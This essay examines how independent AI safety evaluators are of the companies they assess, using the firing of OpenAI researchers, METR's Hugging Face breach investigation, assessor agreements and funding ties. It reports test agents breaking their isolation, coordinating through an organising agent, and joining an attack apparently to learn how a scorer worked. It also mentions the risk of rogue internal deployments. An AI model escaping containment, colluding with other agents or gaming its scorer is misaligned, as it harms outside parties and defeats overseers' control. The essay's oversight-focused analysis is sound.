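Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

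The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. While looking for the source of a leak about its model designs, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, who had worked on the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier.

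OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI's research leaders said on October 9 that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. The leaders didn't explain what the breach was. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason they were fired.

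These accounts may be compatible. OpenAI's original explanation also mentioned work with an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A company can fire someone for how he talked to an evaluator without objecting to the safety concerns he raised. Since OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or the company enforced a vague one harshly.

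For evaluators, the effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for these conversations. An evaluator who doesn't know how a company stores its records needs employees to say what is missing. A tenured professor couldn't have lost her job as Korbak did, but she wouldn't have known about the model designs that worried him.

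### Six days on the premises

The investigation Korbak worked on shows what a nonprofit can do after something goes wrong. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

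OpenAI had been running agents on a hacking test, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators published these findings about six weeks after the attack. The findings were highly embarrassing for OpenAI, so the company's power to redact and its control of access did not prevent serious criticism.

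The inquiry was originally planned to last two days. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and it supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They then learned that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, not a stage of some project as they had thought. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the public account might have left out that agent's role in coordinating the others.

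Even six days was very little time for three people to get through about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or roughly 72 per person per day. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. They could study events between June 26 and July 13, but not earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to prevent another attack. So they could report what the agents did but not judge how well the company responded. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions,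 except where the report notes it.

METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, although they stand by its conclusions. This unusually honest disclosure is good evidence that dependence on access can influence what an evaluator writes, even without payment.

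### Who edits the evaluators?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on October 5, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work on their premises, might take trade secrets to a rival. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

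Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

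The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

But a right to redact secrets can be almost as powerful as a right to approve the report. Details of how a company trained a model may be both commercially valuable and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. Someone familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

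Anthropic's October agreement with METR is an example of the overlap. It gives METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic told its employees that they should share information with them. The exceptions include the architecture of its models, because Anthropic considers the risk of a leak too high. But architecture also matters for safety, because today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the Hugging Face investigators relied on this text to work out why the agents had joined the attack. Balesni and Korbak worried that new architectures would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who can't ask about architecture may not find out whether a company is about to lose one of its best ways of noticing misbehaviour.

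### The November agreements

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, none of them a university. It said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that AI companies had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced length | Main limits |
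|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success | None | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
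| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | None | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published the clearest rules on disclosure, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

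That last rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also means that an employee's warning about something nobody wrote down can reach the public only if the company agrees. Readers will at least learn that OpenAI refused, and many refusals would make the company look bad, so it has some reason to cooperate.

Sam Altman had promised more on September 12, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Zvi argues that the November terms are nothing like that, because the projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. He adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member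 of an assessor's team. The three fired researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled hearing evaluators bargain with OpenAI for slightly better access, and asking his colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made a public commitment.

The agreements are still a large improvement on August. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. The assessors will also see unreleased models, training data and earlier versions of models, which almost no outside researcher has seen before. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But it hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, and Anthropic's October deal with METR suggests that a company can offer much more.

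### Who pays the evaluators?

METR probably won't need money from AI companies soon. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026), and it has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it needs people who might otherwise work at those companies and must compete with them on pay.

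METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It says its donors include the Audacious Project, several large foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Some financial connections to these companies remain. Jane Street has invested in Anthropic, and METR has also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round. Neither connection shows that a donor has tried to influence METR's findings, but some of METR's supporters may gain if a company it assesses does well.

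METR depends on companies much more for access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023 and describes 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release the weights of many of their models. METR might have done simpler versions of some of the 19 through a public API, but it couldn't have examined unreleased models or internal monitoring that way.

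METR has published bad news about companies it partners with. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission. METR says it had more editorial independence on that project than on earlier ones.

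Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, of which $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. The list leaves out small donations and the value of commercial contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower. Coefficient Giving doesn't build AI models, but Epoch AI would have trouble replacing its donations. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

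OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Under their contract, Epoch AI couldn't reveal this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and claimed a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know that OpenAI was paying for them, or that it could see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping some back for its own tests.

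OpenAI's funding didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing unwelcome results. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 for an earlier version with more computing power. The damage came from keeping the sponsorship secret, because people who read the December score couldn't take it into account. Epoch AI now promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and asks partners for full editorial independence. It worked with OpenAI again in 2026, including on an audit of FrontierMath.

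Other evaluators take money from the companies they examine. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to be its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, CNBC reports. If Anthropic applies its rule for new evaluators to Faculty, it will both pay for Faculty's reports and have the right to approve them. Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

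### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes researchers' conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. It was a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

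Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were about as sound as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient received. A company can still influence the outcome by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may also be innocent, because manufacturers may prefer to test treatments that already look promising.

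The comparison with AI works best for companies' papers about their own models. Like a drug manufacturer, an AI company pays for the study, chooses the tests and can decline to publish. The comparison works less well for METR, which takes no payment but still needs the company's goodwill. The effect might be larger in AI, since drug companies in many countries must register trials in advance and show regulators their data. It might also be harder to detect. Unlike a tobacco company, an AI company can benefit from a finding that its product is dangerous, so it isn't obvious which papers to count as favourable.

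So the 34% figure is a good reason to discount sponsored research somewhat, but we can't use it to estimate how much to discount AI safety papers. Making that estimate would require a large set of similar AI studies with different funders, which nobody seems to have collected.

### Pressure on universities

University researchers take company money too. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 19 of 33 AI ethics professors (58%) had done so. The sample is small, so the true share at similar departments could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 75%, and the count dates from 2020, before the boom in generative AI. It also doesn't show how much these professors depended on the money, or whether they were gentler on companies than the other 14. A professor who once accepted a small grant from Google is less exposed to company pressure than an evaluator whose whole budget comes from the company it assesses.

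The dependence on company models that Aitken and colleagues found is also milder than an evaluator's, because a company can't take back an open-weight model to punish one professor. It can stop releasing new ones, but that would affect every researcher and many of its customers.

American professors have had more reason to fear their government. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands that included changes to hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September. Columbia agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million in a settlement that restored most of its lost grants. The National Science Foundation stopped supporting research meant to combat misinformation, a subject universities publish far more on than AI companies do. It also made fewer new grants, so researchers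 who lost a grant were less likely to replace it.

This pressure wasn't mainly about AI safety, and there is little sign that it has stopped professors from criticising AI companies. But it shows that tenure protects a professor's salary much better than her laboratory. A professor who has lost her grants can still write, but may have no students or computers to test a model with. A university can also close a research group itself, as Oxford did with FHI.

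Nonprofits with private donors are less exposed to this kind of pressure, but they can still face it. In March 2025 Wired reported that the US government had told partners of its AI Safety Institute, which include universities and nonprofits, to drop references to AI safety from their shared work and to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

It isn't clear that a university would have negotiated better terms with OpenAI in November. Tenure doesn't override a contract, so a professor who signed a confidentiality agreement would face the same redactions as Apollo. But she could turn down bad terms, or criticise the company and lose her access, and still have a job and other research to do. METR can survive being shut out by one company, but if every company shut it out, it would have little left to assess except open-weight and public models.

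### Scoring the three settings

Personal ties are the hardest part to judge, because people move so often. Balesni worked at Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Apollo is now examining OpenAI. Greenblatt has moved from Redwood to METR, and Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Professors have these ties too. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became head of its Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the fired researchers addressed in their letter.

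Critics with ties to the people they examine aren't always more lenient. Greenblatt had publicly called for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach before METR hired him to help with it, so a reader could instead suspect him of being too harsh. But the field is so small that an evaluator who wants staff with experience of frontier models will often have to hire someone who knows the people under examination.

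The scores below are judgments about a typical group in each setting:

| Part | Company safety team | Safety nonprofit | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Weak: the company pays | Fairly strong if donors pay | Mixed: public grants and some company money |
| Appointment | Weak: the company hires and fires | Mixed: it hires its own staff, but the company chooses whom to admit | Strong with tenure, weak for students and postdocs |
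| Access | Strong but uneven | Mixed: sometimes deep, usually by invitation | Weak: mostly APIs and open-weight models |
| Publication | Weak: the company has editorial control | Mixed: its own conclusions, the company's redactions | Strong unless it signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Personal ties | Weak | Weak: staff move between evaluators and companies | Mixed |

Adding up each column would be misleading, because one weakness can outweigh several good scores. A university group with four good scores still can't check an unreleased model it has never seen. A company team may have perfect access, but it can't reassure the public if its employer approves every sentence it publishes. Universities are best placed to check claims that anyone can test on a public model. Evaluators such as METR are the only outsiders who have done much checking of unreleased models and internal safeguards,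 and the companies have largely set the terms.

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, and this is probably the easiest part to improve. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The policy nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations that would test whether companies meet safety criteria. California's governor has signed two bills based on this idea, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, thinks that without government oversight, evaluators may start approving whatever the companies want to keep their business.

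A licence alone might not prevent that if companies could still pick the most lenient evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

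The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the auditors' appointment rather than their pay or the rechecking. Gujarat's auditors could also compare their readings with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. The White House Accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.
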